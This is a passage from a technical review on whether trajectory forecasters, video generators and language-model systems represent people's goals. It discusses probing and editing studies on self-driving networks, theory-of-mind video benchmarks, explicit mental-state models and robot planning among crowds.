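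The set-up favours scripts, because the players were following instructions that the researchers had first written as programs. Jha and colleagues also tested ROTE in a simulated household, where language models controlled the agents and had chores such as clearing the toys from a bedroom. ROTE again predicted the next action better than the other methods, although it only had to choose among 19 broad actions. When the researchers restricted its programs to a fixed list of states and transitions, the predictions got significantly worse. Jha and colleagues suggest that inferring goals may work better in settings like the household.

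Scripts can also predict behaviour in new surroundings. After watching an agent for 20 steps in one layout, ROTE used the same programs to predict its next 10 actions in another. It was less accurate than when the layout stayed the same, but still more accurate than the other methods. A script like "patrol anticlockwise" applies in any room with walls, just as a goal like "wants coffee" applies wherever the café is, so good predictions in a new layout are not by themselves evidence of a goal.

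Behaviour written as code can still include goals. In one of the researchers' examples, ROTE observes a robot putting a toy on a chair and infers a program for bringing toys to chairs. Such a program has to check which toys are not yet on chairs and continue until none are left. Having every toy on a chair is close to an outcome the robot acts to bring about, and a planner could extract it from the code. The program for "move up if possible, otherwise down" contains no such outcome. Both programs are short and predict well, and ROTE's scoring does not favour programs that contain a goal.

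## What is found inside self-driving prediction models

ROTE writes its predictions as readable programs. The neural networks that forecast traffic for self-driving cars store what they learn as long lists of numbers, so finding out what they represent takes more work. A typical network receives a map and about a second of each nearby road user's movements, and produces several possible paths for the next eight seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 111 m in that time, often enough to reach a junction, where its path depends on the driver's destination.

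### Reading and editing a network's state

As such a network processes a scene, it computes an internal state for each road user, for example a list h of 128 numbers. Researchers can train a linear probe on these lists to act as a simple classifier. To look for speed, they sort the road users into classes such as slow and fast, and fit a set of weights w<sub>c</sub> and a constant b<sub>c</sub> for each class c:

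score(c) = w<sub>c</sub> · h + b<sub>c</sub>.

The probe picks the class with the highest score. Training the probe doesn't change the network. With four classes, the probe has 4 × 129 = 516 adjustable numbers, too few to do much computation of its own. If the probe classifies new examples correctly, speed is decodable from the network's state and therefore embedded in it. Speed may still be embedded if the probe fails, but in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

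A probe can also succeed when the network has done nothing useful. Many forecasting models receive each car's past speed as an input, so their internal states probably still contain it. Researchers can check for this by training a second probe on the raw input. If both probes are right 95% of the time, the network may only have passed the information along, but if the second probe's accuracy drops to 60%, the network has computed something that the probe couldn't get from the raw input.

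Neither probe shows whether the network uses the information, as Liao and Cao's pendulum network illustrated. To find out, researchers need an intervention, which edits the internal state while the network is running:

h′ = h + αv.

Here v is a direction that represents the quantity, such as the difference between the typical states for fast and slow cars, and α sets the size of the edit. If the cars in the forecasts speed up accordingly, the network uses speed in prediction. Showing that speed is also available to a planner would require checking that the planner receives and responds to it.

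### Probes for measurable motion

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) applied probes and interventions to three forecasting networks, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. The probes classified road users by speed, acceleration, direction and type, such as pedestrian or vehicle, and all of them did well. On recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars, the speed probe for RedMotion was right 94.5% of the time, and the direction probe reached 80% accuracy early in training.

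The networks receive past positions, orientations, speeds and accelerations as inputs, and the main results include no probe on the raw input. The high scores therefore show that these quantities are decodable, but not that the networks had to infer them.

The interventions are more informative. For each feature, Taş and Wagner took pairs of opposite examples, such as slow and fast road users, and reduced the differences between the network's internal states to a single direction, called a control vector. Adding the speed vector changed the forecast speed almost in proportion to the size of the edit (correlation of 0.99). In one example, raising a car's speed before a right turn also changed its predicted route to fit the lanes, so the network combined the edited speed with the map. The acceleration vector could make the network predict that a car at a junction would brake hard or pull away.

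The label on a control vector can be misleading. The vector for type of road user runs from pedestrian to vehicle, but it is only 11 degrees from the speed vector and 7 degrees from the acceleration vector. Unrelated directions in a 128-dimensional space are usually close to 90 degrees apart. Vehicles move faster than pedestrians, so adding the "vehicle" vector probably does little more than increase the predicted speed. A vector labeled "in a hurry" could also turn out to be the speed vector.

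One experiment examines driving style, which is close to what a driver wants. Taş and Wagner note that driving styles vary in aggressiveness, which leads to higher or lower speeds. To imitate a calmer style, they stretched the first half of each recorded future path over the full period, which halved the speeds. The average error of RedMotion's best path rose to 3.27 m on these altered recordings, and subtracting the speed vector reduced it to 1.17 m. The subtraction corrects for slower driving whatever its cause, so it treats a relaxed driver the same as one who is lost or looking for a parking space. Taş and Wagner chose physically measurable features and did not probe for destinations or wants.

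### Where the other cars will be

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for predictions about other drivers inside three networks trained on Waymo recordings. One learned to drive by imitating the recorded drivers, and another by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator). The third, SMART, learned to predict the paths of many vehicles at once. The researchers divided the 100 m square around the car into 64 smaller squares, each 12.5 m wide, the distance a car covers in one second at 45 km/h. They then trained probes to find which square another vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later.

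A probe's gain is its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, minus the score of a probe on the raw input. For the imitation network, the gain at one second rose from 2 percentage points after training on 100 scenes to 7 points after 10,000, then levelled off. The total score stayed below 10%, while a probe for the future position of the network's own car scored above 50%. The imitation network evidently represents what its own car will do much more clearly than what other drivers will do.

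If a network inferred where other drivers were going, its advantage over the raw input should stay level or grow at longer horizons, where destinations matter more. In the imitation network trained on 80,000 scenes, the advantage shrank from 6 points at one second to less than 2 at four seconds. In the reinforcement-learning network trained on 10,000 scenes, it fell from 6 points to slightly below zero. Only SMART's advantage stayed level or rose a little. SMART is also the only one of the three trained to predict other vehicles, which fits Liao and Cao's finding that a network's training target determines what it represents. But SMART's result could equally come from better representing lanes and turning speeds as from estimating destinations.

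Finding destinations with a probe in the other two networks would be weak evidence that the networks had inferred them, because the paper lists goal coordinates among their inputs, both for the car itself and for the vehicles around it.

More training data helped the imitation and reinforcement-learning networks ignore distant vehicles, but they still represented nearby vehicles moving away about as well as those coming closer. This distinction matters most before a collision. In simulated near-collisions, Jeon and colleagues checked when the probes began to pick out the area around the dangerous vehicle. In the imitation network, the signal was weak and diffuse four, three and two seconds beforehand and became clear only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash. The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern, though it crashed so rarely that there were few cases to examine.

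The researchers then changed the network's internal state to indicate a different future position for another vehicle, and used a probe later in the network to read where the network's own car now planned to go. In some scenes they moved that vehicle's predicted position into the car's path to see whether the plan would adapt. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one.

| Network | Plan adapted to a new obstacle | Plan improved after a correction |
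|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 scenes | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The imitation network changed its route in 20 of 23 scenes that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of 15. These results suggest that a prediction about another vehicle can be available to the part of a network that plans. But the researchers tested only a few scenes, which they selected themselves, and they read the new plans from a probe instead of letting the car drive. They also edited a predicted position up to four seconds ahead, so the same edit would represent a driver changing lanes to reach an exit and one drifting because he has fallen asleep.

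### Removing other road users

Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 simulated scenes. When every other vehicle was gone, the imitation and reinforcement-learning networks left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. The effect was smaller in networks trained on more data. The researchers conclude that the networks had partly come to depend on traffic being present, probably because Waymo's recordings rarely show a car alone.

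Random removal takes away some vehicles that matter along with those that don't. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) separated the two. Five people viewed each scene and marked every road user that might have influenced the driving of the Waymo car that recorded it. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if at least one of the five marked it, and on average only 13% were. They then deleted the rest and had several leading networks forecast the Waymo car's path again.

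Removing the irrelevant vehicles hardly changed the average error. For the MultiPath++ network, the error of the best of six predicted paths rose from 0.376 to 0.395 m, or about 5%. The changes in individual scenes were much larger, but they partly cancelled out because the forecast improved in 43% of scenes. The error in a scene changed by an average of 0.141 m in either direction, or 37.5% of the original error. Across all the models, this figure ranged from 25 to 38%. In one scene, a network that had correctly predicted a right turn no longer did so once the irrelevant vehicles were gone.

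Deleting relevant road users shifted the error by 0.145 m on average across the models, compared with 0.051 m for deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons why irrelevant road users still affect the error. The networks may have memorised accidental features of the training scenes, such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or may use other vehicles to infer where the road is, even though they receive a map. Some forecasts broke the rules of the road when those vehicles were deleted. Randomly deleting stationary vehicles during training reduced the average shift in one model's error from 0.226 to 0.183 m.

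The forecasts' dependence on irrelevant vehicles suggests that they rest partly on behavioural regularities, since a driver rarely turns right because of parked cars she ignores. However, the annotators judged which road users influenced the driver, and a vehicle can be evidence of her goal without influencing her. For example, a full car park beside a stadium suggests that the next car will turn in. If removing those parked cars changes a forecast, the network may have been using them as a clue to the driver's destination or relying on a meaningless correlation, and the test cannot show which.

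### What "intention" means to engineers

Papers on self-driving often report that a network predicts drivers' intentions, which sounds like a claim that it models what they want. The survey *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an intention as a deliberate tendency to take an action or achieve a goal, and as the internal reason for behaviour. But most of the data it covers label only whether a pedestrian will cross the road or whether a vehicle will change lanes. Of 17 collections of recordings, only LOKI lists destinations among its annotations.

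The word often refers to something even further from a want. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*, describe a forecaster that led Waymo's public rankings in May 2022. It starts from 64 "intention points". To find them, the researchers took the endpoint e<sub>i</sub> of every recorded path, measured from the road user's current position, and used a standard clustering method to look for the points c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>64</sub> that make this sum as small as possible:

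Σ<sub>i</sub> min<sub>k</sub> ‖e<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>k</sub>‖².

Each intention point is the centre of a group of endpoints. The network starts from all 64 points, predicts a path for each and estimates how likely that path is.

Two drivers who go straight ahead at 50 km/h for eight seconds share an intention point, even if one is going to a hospital and the other to a cinema. If the first driver slows to 30 km/h, she ends up 67 m ahead instead of 111 m and may get a different intention point, although she still wants to reach the hospital. Like the "goals" in Y-net, the pedestrian forecaster, these points move when the length of the forecast changes. They also ignore the layout of the road. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes a version that generates new points for each scene, but these are still places where the vehicle is likely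 to be when the forecast ends.

More recent systems use "intent" in much the same way. In *Auto-JEPA* (2026), "driving intent" is a compressed description of the car's own future path, given as eight points. *BLInD* (Pegado, Hire and colleagues, 2026) defines a driver's intent as a probability distribution over her path for the next two seconds. Its network, built at the self-driving company Wayve, estimates this from the vehicle's type and its recent speed, steering and indicator use, without a camera or a map. The indicator is the only input that a driver uses to announce what she is about to do, but including it did not consistently improve the results. Over two seconds, her speed and steering probably already reveal most turns.

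This kind of intent can be useful without representing a goal. Pegado and colleagues tested an emergency braking rule that brakes only if all ten predicted paths lead to a collision. In difficult scenes without a collision, the rule braked in 0.06% of cases, compared with 1.51% for a rule that assumes the car will hold its current speed and turn. The ten-path rule still scored 98.7% on scenes with a real collision ahead. The braking system can use the predicted paths without knowing where the driver is going.

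### What a driver's posture reveals

A driver's body may reveal a manoeuvre before the car's motion changes. In *DriveMotion*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) extracted 393 hours of movements by 360 drivers from video taken inside their cars. Shortly before and during the start of a manoeuvre, the drivers' arms moved 3.4 times as much as in steady driving on the same routes. The researchers trained a network to forecast posture. They then trained a linear probe on the network's internal state to predict, from eight seconds of posture, whether a particular manoeuvre would begin in the next two seconds.

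The probe's precision, averaged over alarm thresholds, was 2.8 times that of guessing for left turns and 2.9 times for hard braking. The signal was still weak. Left turns followed 1.1% of the recordings, so only about 3 in 100 left-turn alarms would be right. The improvement over guessing was smaller for right turns, slowing down and speeding up, and the probe did not reliably beat guessing for lane changes.

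A small network trained directly on the postures did about as well as the probe. Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal lies in the movements themselves and does not depend on anything special about the forecaster. The result shows that posture contains information about some manoeuvres and that this information can be decoded from the forecaster, but not that learning to forecast made it infer anyone's intention. A manoeuvre is also only a means to a goal, and sometimes just a reaction. Drivers often brake hard in response to danger, so their posture beforehand may reflect alarm at something ahead.

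### Same motion, different goal

No published study seems to have probed a traffic prediction model for a driver's destination, urgency or preferences. One obstacle is a lack of labels. Waymo's standard recordings last about nine seconds and usually end long before the driver arrives, so researchers cannot tell from them where the driver was going.

Existing studies support the claims that speed, acceleration and direction are decodable and used in prediction. Probes give weaker evidence that other vehicles' positions are decodable, and edits suggest that the networks' own plans can respond to those positions. Nobody has shown that goals are decodable, let alone used. Goals could still be embedded, because a forecaster that predicts turns well must use whatever clues to the turns its inputs contain. But it might use those clues to predict only that a car will turn left, without representing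 the driver's goal.

An experiment could separate the two by comparing drivers who have moved in the same way so far but have different goals. The network's input must include something besides their movements that reveals those goals, because identical inputs would produce identical internal states, and no probe could then tell the drivers apart.

Suppose delivery vans approach a junction with a bakery on one side and a laundry on the other. Each van is returning to one of the two shops, and researchers know which from its delivery schedule. They train a forecaster only to predict the vans' paths in many towns, where the shops stand in different places. The forecaster's input includes the shops and the markings on the vans. For the test, they go to new towns and choose pairs of vans with matching positions and speeds up to the junction. They first confirm that a probe given only those movements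 cannot predict which shop a van is going to.

A probe on the network's internal state could succeed just by detecting the vans' markings, so the researchers include unmarked vans, which can be identified by their earlier stops at flour mills or hotels. They train the probe on marked vans and test it on unmarked ones. If it works, the network represents something that both clues have in common. This common element could still be the direction of the turn, so the training and test sets must both include junctions with the bakery on the left and others with it on the right.

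The researchers then change "bakery" to "laundry" in the network's internal state and check whether the predicted path turns towards the laundry, whichever side it is on. An edit that only meant "turn right" would send the van the wrong way at half the junctions. The researchers also close the street to the laundry. If the network represents the laundry as a place the driver is trying to reach, the forecast should show the van taking another route. If it represents the laundry only as where the path usually ends, the forecast may stop at the barrier or run through it.

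Testing for urgency requires a different comparison, because hurried drivers usually go faster. The researchers could have volunteers drive in a simulator, promise some of them a bonus for arriving early, and after a few minutes put them all in the same slow queue. If a probe can identify the hurried drivers while everyone is moving at the same speed, it isn't detecting their current speed, though it might be detecting how fast they drove before. Adding the direction it finds should then make a driver in the forecast more likely to take a faster side road when one appears, rather than just speed up the whole path, as Taş and Wagner's speed vector would.

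Researchers could test whether a planner can use a goal by giving one planner only the van's predicted path and another both the path and the shop decoded as its goal. When the street to the laundry closes, the second planner could leave room for the van to turn round before the van starts to slow down.

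## Video generators asked to show what a person does next

A video generator has to draw the whole person, including where she looks and what she picks up, whereas a traffic forecaster describes a driver by little more than position and speed. The generator turns a written description, and often a starting picture, into a clip a few seconds long. Most current generators use diffusion. During training, an algorithm adds random noise to a recorded clip, and the network learns to remove it using the clip's caption. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps.

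Many researchers treat video generators as world models because continuing a picture of a falling cup convincingly requires getting the fall right. Nvidia trained its Cosmos models on 20 million hours of video as a foundation for robots and simulation, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). *WorldModelBench*, a benchmark for such systems, describes them as candidates for supporting decisions in robotics and self-driving. Some researchers dispute the label, and *World Models* cites an argument that realistic pictures do not imply causal understanding. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) holds that a simulator, unlike a mere content generator, has an internal state of the world. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that video models learn how a scene changes without explicitly modelling such a state.

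What people want is hard to learn from recordings, which show behaviour but seldom the reason for it. Captions sometimes include the reason, so a video generator, unlike a pedestrian forecaster, can also learn about what people want from text.

### One picture, two states of mind

*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video generators can turn a state of mind into behaviour. Each test consists of a picture and a prompt that describes what the person in the picture perceives, believes or wants, but not what the person does next. Each of the 372 pictures has two prompts, making 744 tests. The two prompts differ only in the state of mind they describe, and each calls for a different action.

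In one scene, a person wants to rest on a freshly painted chair and keep their clothes clean. They should sit down if they believe the paint is dry and stay standing if they believe it is wet. Li, Liu and colleagues meant to keep action verbs out of the prompts, but this one mentions the wish to sit. A generator could therefore get the dry-paint case right just by illustrating that verb, though it would then get the wet-paint case wrong.

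Eleven models produced clips of five to eight seconds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that takes both text and video, judged them. On a sample of 100 clips, it agreed with the majority of ten human experts 92% of the time about whether the person did the right thing.

| Generator | Visual quality (out of 5) | Right action (%) | Scene stays consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 3.8 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
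| Kling V3 | 4.1 | 47.2 | 66.3 |
| Wan2.6 | 4.2 | 39.0 | 59.9 |
| Wan2.2 | 4.4 | 28.7 | 54.0 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 3.8 | 13.0 | 32.5 |
| LTX2.3 | 4.3 | 11.9 | 58.7 |

The other five models' scores fell within the same ranges, except that HunyuanVideo1.5 kept the scene consistent in 68.3% of its clips, slightly more often than Kling. Visual quality did not indicate how well a model predicted actions. Veo 3.1 had the highest share of right actions, though it tied for the lowest visual quality.

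A generator that ignored the state of mind altogether could be right at most half the time. Suppose that for a given picture it shows the first action with probability p and the second with probability q, whichever prompt it receives. Its average accuracy on the two prompts is then

(p + q)/2 ≤ 50%,

because p and q cannot add up to more than 1. Only Veo 3.1 exceeds this limit. To reach 59.5%, it must have got both prompts right for at least 2 × 59.5 − 100 = 19% of the pictures, so its behaviour does depend on the state of mind. The other models may respond to it too, but their overall scores do not prove it.

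Li, Liu and colleagues also report how often each model got both prompts for a picture right, but those figures cannot cover all the prompts. Wan2.6 reportedly got both right in 51.1% of pairs. Even if it had failed both prompts in every other pair, 51.1% of its clips would show the right action, but its overall figure is 39.0%. The numbers for Kling conflict in the same way. The pair results probably leave out some of the clips, so they don't show how often the models follow a change of mind.

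Veo 3.1 did about as well when told what a person wanted as when told what they believed. It showed the right action for 61.6% of prompts about desires, 58.3% of those about beliefs and 58.6% of those about perception. These differences could easily be due to chance.

### The omniscient bias

If a man wrongly believes that an empty box contains the object he wants, a video of what he does next should show him opening the box. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, generators frequently show people acting on what is true instead, so the man might go straight to where the object really is. They call this the omniscient bias, but give no count of how often it occurs. One of the small networks tested with moving shapes made a similar mistake when it predicted that an agent would look for an object in a place the agent had not seen it moved to.

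A clip in which the man walks straight to the object gets his goal right but wrongly shows him knowing where the object is. A generator could therefore represent goals well and still have the omniscient bias. A robot that relied on its forecast would predict the man's position incorrectly, placing him in the wrong part of the room.

The benchmark also supplies the goal in words, so it tests whether a generator can predict actions from a stated goal. A predictor that observes people has to infer what they want from their actions. A high score would show that a stated goal can steer the predicted behaviour, but not that the generator can infer the goal from a recording.

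### Responding to a want that nobody has stated

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SVBench*, come closer to testing that. They started from 30 classic experiments in developmental and social psychology and chose 15 that fit into a clip of five to ten seconds. For each, they made nine prompts across three levels of difficulty, 135 in total. The prompts describe only visible behaviour. In one, a woman repeatedly reaches for a pen under a table but can't get it while a boy watches from nearby, and the video should show him helping her.

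A language model wrote the prompts, and another pass removed some, but not all, of the wording that revealed feelings or gave away the outcome. In an easy prompt about comforting a child, a woman kneels in front of a crying girl and opens her arms, which leaves little to infer. In the hard version, she sits at the other end of the bench.

The table gives averages over the tasks in each group for four of the eight generators.

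| Social situation (score, %) | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 | Wan2.2 | LTX-1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round obstacles, choosing tools | 77 | 74 | 50 | 24 |
| Following another's gaze or pointing | 77 | 78 | 48 | 27 |
| Taking turns, following a leader | 86 | 75 | 56 | 29 |
| Emotion, comfort and help | 85 | 78 | 57 | 29 |
| Queues, personal space, dominance | 74 | 68 | 36 | 31 |
| Helping according to what another can see | 84 | 53 | 33 | 18 |
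| Overall | 79.6 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 27.6 |

These scores are the proportion of yeses when Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, answers five yes-or-no questions about each clip. Two questions are about the social logic, and three are about whether the clip follows the prompt, shows the important cues and looks plausible. The scores are therefore not the share of clips in which people behaved sensibly, and a clip in which the boy ignores the woman could still score 60%. People who rated 160 of the clips were stricter than Gemini about the social logic and more lenient about the rest.

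Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 both scored 100% on comforting someone in distress, but only 62.2% and 48.9%, respectively, on helping someone who cannot reach an object. Hailuo 02 scored highest on the reaching task, at 68.9%. The difference is relevant because handing a woman a pen she can't reach requires some idea of what she wants, while comforting a crying child is a familiar script.

Even showing the boy passing the woman a pen does not require much of a model of what she wants. A video generator could produce the right clip by following the rule that when someone reaches for a thing in vain, a bystander passes it to them. A harder test would put a pen and a coin side by side under the table and first show the woman glancing at a form she has to sign. She would reach the same way if she had just dropped some change, so the boy could tell which object to pick up only from her goal.

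### What a wrong clip can and cannot reveal

A generator may fail to show an action for reasons unrelated to wants. A supplement to the benchmark, *SVBench* (2026), reports on three generators that make 30-second clips. One task was the Sally-Anne test, a standard test of whether children understand false beliefs. In this version, a woman puts a toy mouse in a blue box and leaves the room, and a girl moves the mouse to a red bag. The woman should come back and look in the box. The three models scored 33.3%, 40.0% and 6.7%.

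In the failure that the supplement describes, the woman never left the room and the mouse was still in the blue box at the end, so she had no false belief to act on. The clip shows that the generator could not keep track of a sequence of events, but not how it would handle a false belief. Each score also rests on only three clips, and a score of 6.7% means one yes out of 15.

The scores by difficulty point to the same problem. Kling 2.5 Turbo fell from 58.0% on easy prompts to 44.6% on hard ones, as expected if it needed the extra clues in the easy prompts, but Sora 2 Pro rose from 73.8% to 79.4%. Peng and colleagues suggest that strong models can infer what should happen from very little, and that additional gestures only give them more to draw and get wrong. The benchmark therefore partly measures how well a generator can fit a list of events into eight seconds.

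A success is also hard to interpret, because a video generator does not learn from video alone. Its text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that guide the picture, often comes from a model trained on large amounts of writing. If a prompt mentions a thirsty man and a tap, the encoder may already associate the two. Some systems also have a language model rewrite the prompt before the video model receives it. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) improved results by training the rewriter with rewards for prompts that led to correct solutions, kept the user's intent and matched the starting image. With Wan2.2 as the video model, the score on a set of visual reasoning problems was 44.48, compared with 40.26 for a rewriter trained without those rewards. Most of the improvement came from the reward for correct solutions. The problems were not about people's wants, but a rewriter could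 also help with the man and the empty box by predicting that he would open it and adding that to the prompt.

Removing the text prompt could separate the two. Researchers could give a generator a silent recording of a woman who passes over the tea several times and takes the coffee, then a frame in which the cups have swapped places, and have it continue the clip. They could also look for a variable inside the network that tracks her choice and edit it, as Taş and Wagner did with speed in traffic forecasters. Neither benchmark does this, so neither shows whether goals can be decoded from a video generator.

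The large differences between models suggest the ability is growing. Wan2.6 showed the right action in 39.0% of the MindWorldBench clips, against 28.7% for the earlier Wan2.2. Size does not explain the ranking, since CogVideoX, with 5 billion parameters, scored 27.7% and LTX2.3, with 22 billion, scored 11.9%. Google released Veo 3.1, the best model in the comparison, in October 2025, almost a year before the results appeared.

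Neither benchmark seems to have published results for newer generators, which are not far ahead of the older ones on other tests. The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* reports that Seedance 2.0 led a broad test called WorldReasonBench with an overall score of 39.8, while Sora 2 did best on scenes centred on people. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* gives Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1 almost the same overall score on another benchmark, 3.52 and 3.55. Neither test separately measures how well generators account for what people want, so these results don't establish that progress on this ability has stopped.

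### Writing mental states into the model

Some researchers think world models should represent mental states explicitly. In *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review of more than 100 studies, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish physical world models, which track properties such as position and material, from mental world models, which also track beliefs, goals and emotions. They write that existing world models do not deal with "mental laws" at all. This is true of how engineers specify those models, which have no variable labelled "goal". But a network can learn things its engineers did not specify, as the small transformers that predicted an agent's favourite object in a new place illustrate.

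Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, offer a formal argument for the additional variables. They divide the state of the world into a physical part s<sub>phys</sub> and a mental part s<sub>ment</sub>. A model that keeps only the physical part must go wrong whenever two mental states would lead to different actions a in the same physical situation:

P(a | s<sub>phys</sub>, s<sub>ment</sub>) ≠ P(a | s<sub>phys</sub>, s′<sub>ment</sub>).

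In one example, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she is looking away. Where she looks for the mug depends on whether she noticed, even though the objects are in the same positions either way.

The argument is correct about a model given only the room's current arrangement. A video predictor also has the earlier frames, which show that she was looking away, and it could use them to predict where she will look without any variable for her beliefs. The argument's physical description also leaves out her brain. In the molecule-by-molecule simulation, her physical state would differ depending on whether she had noticed.

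Fei and Zhao then built a system called MENTIS, which needs no training of its own. A language model reads a short scene and writes down its physical and mental state, including what each person believes and wants. It works out what the person in question can observe, simulates what would follow from each of six possible actions, and rates the results. A fixed rule picks the action with the best rating. They tested the system with eight language models on 448 scenes, mostly written stories, along with 100 picture stories and 28 videos.

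| Method | Average F1 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Six options without the story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Free reasoning, then an answer | 74.6 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without physical states | 71.4 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| People | 98.5 |

Writing down mental states clearly helped, especially in scenes where people deal with one another. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the eight, the full system raised the score from 66.5% to 92.9% on interpersonal scenes and from 74.0% to 88.0% on scenes about objects and resources. Fei and Zhao conclude that predicting human decisions requires explicit mental modelling.

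The evidence supports a weaker claim. The language models received no further training, so any information they used about beliefs and wants was already in them, and MENTIS only made them set it out in order. Free reasoning alone closed almost half the gap between a direct answer and the full system. The full system's advantage over a direct answer was also smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol (21.1 points) than for the much older GPT-4.1 (28.0 points), which would be odd if there were a fixed limit on how well models could predict without an explicit mental state. The ratings reward actions that are socially appropriate as well as likely, so they suit well-behaved characters better than real people.

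Wang and Tong (2026) describe a similar system in *Beyond Large Language Models*. It scores 40 mental factors after each event in a story and carries some of them over to the next. It correctly answered 96.48% of 1,420 questions about how characters' beliefs, feelings, intentions and behaviour change, compared with 84.35% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best standalone language model tested. None of these models was its maker's strongest, so the advantage over a leading model may be smaller.

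In both systems the goals are easy to read because the designers told a language model to write them down, and a planner could use them as input. This resembles the Bayesian model of moving shapes, in which the researchers gave goals their own variable. The written goals are still interpretations. Fei and Zhao check theirs against annotations by people who know what the story is supposed to mean, but a recording of a stranger in the street has no such annotations.

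In *Human-Oriented World Model*, Hou, Mou and colleagues (2026) instead propose a model that would follow one person, such as a badminton player in training, over many meetings. It would estimate her present condition, such as how tired she is, and forecast how she would respond to another exercise or to a rest. A separate policy would then compare the forecasts with her goals, preferences and limits, and suggest what to do. The model may include her goals where they help to predict her, but the policy needs them either way, because a forecast that she will be exhausted in ten minutes doesn't determine whether she would mind. So far, Hou and colleagues offer a framework with hypothetical examples and report no experiments.

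Researchers are adding mental states by hand, which shows that they do not trust ordinary training to supply them in a usable form. This is not evidence that training for prediction could never do so. To test that, someone would have to train two networks on the same recordings of people, give only one network labels for what the people wanted, and see whether that network's advantage shrank as the number of recordings grew.

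## Acting on inferred goals: a car among drivers and a robot in a furnished room

A robot or a car that moves among people has to predict what they will do and also choose its own actions. To choose, it needs to know how people would respond to each action it might take, including actions that nobody in its training data took. A driver joining a motorway, for example, needs to know where the car in the next lane will be if she moves over now and where it will be if she waits.

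A forecaster estimates P(future | past). A planner needs

P(future | past, a)

for every action a that it is considering. Recordings often leave gaps in this second quantity. If the recorded drivers merged only where they had plenty of room, the data contain no examples of someone merging into a small gap. A model that has learned only behavioural regularities from these recordings has little to go on. A model that represents the other driver as wanting to avoid a crash can work out that she will probably brake.

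### A robot that stops in a crowd

In the 1990s, a robot called RHINO worked as a tour guide in Bonn. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study of robots among people before 2010 used the same basic design, in which the robot first predicts where everyone will be and then looks for a path that avoids those places.

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studied how this design fails in dense crowds. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

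For example, four people walk side by side down a corridor 4 m wide, towards a robot 0.6 m wide. Each person takes up 0.6 m, which leaves 1.6 m of free space. If they spread out evenly, they leave five gaps of 0.32 m, all too narrow for the robot. But if the two people in the middle each move 0.2 m aside, the gap between them grows to 0.72 m and the robot can pass.

Trautman and Krause found that neither the predictions for individual people nor the uncertainty in them had much to do with the problem. Uncertainty does make a robot allow for many possible positions, which can fill the whole corridor after a few seconds. But even a robot that knew exactly where each person would walk in its absence would find no gap there, because it wouldn't know that people make way. Its own experience doesn't correct the mistake, because a robot that always stops never sees anyone make way for a moving one.

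Trautman, Ma and colleagues argue in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates people's cooperation. Their method predicts the robot's path and the people's paths together. Freezing is probably also why Mundane's 2026 robot, which assumed that pedestrians would keep the same velocity, so often ran out of time in dense crowds.

A robot can anticipate cooperation without a model of what anyone wants. The rule that people step about 20 cm aside for an approaching robot describes only their behaviour, and it is enough to get the robot down the corridor. The freezing robot therefore shows that a planner must predict how people will respond to it, but leaves open whether the planner must also model their reasons.

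### Planning around a driver's response

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated car an explicit model of what a driver wants. The car used this model to predict how the driver would respond to each of its possible manoeuvres. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in full.

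The first stage was inverse reinforcement learning. One person drove in a simulator among cars that followed preset routes. The researchers assumed that this driver's reward at each moment was a weighted sum of five features:

r<sub>H</sub> = w<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>5</sub>φ<sub>5</sub>.

The features measured how close the driver was to the edge of the road and to the middle of the lane, how the speed compared with the limit, whether the car pointed along the road, and how near it was to another car. An algorithm then looked for the weights w that made the recorded driving most probable under the exponential rule, treating whole stretches of driving as the options. The researchers therefore decided in advance what a driver could care about, which did not include a destination, and used the recordings only to estimate how much each feature mattered.

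In the second stage, the car planned a short sequence of its own actions, u<sub>R</sub>. For any such plan, it predicted that the driver would choose the actions with the highest total reward for her:

u<sub>H</sub>*(u<sub>R</sub>) = the u<sub>H</sub> that maximises R<sub>H</sub>(u<sub>R</sub>, u<sub>H</sub>).

It then chose the plan that would give the highest total of its own reward, R<sub>R</sub>, once she had responded:

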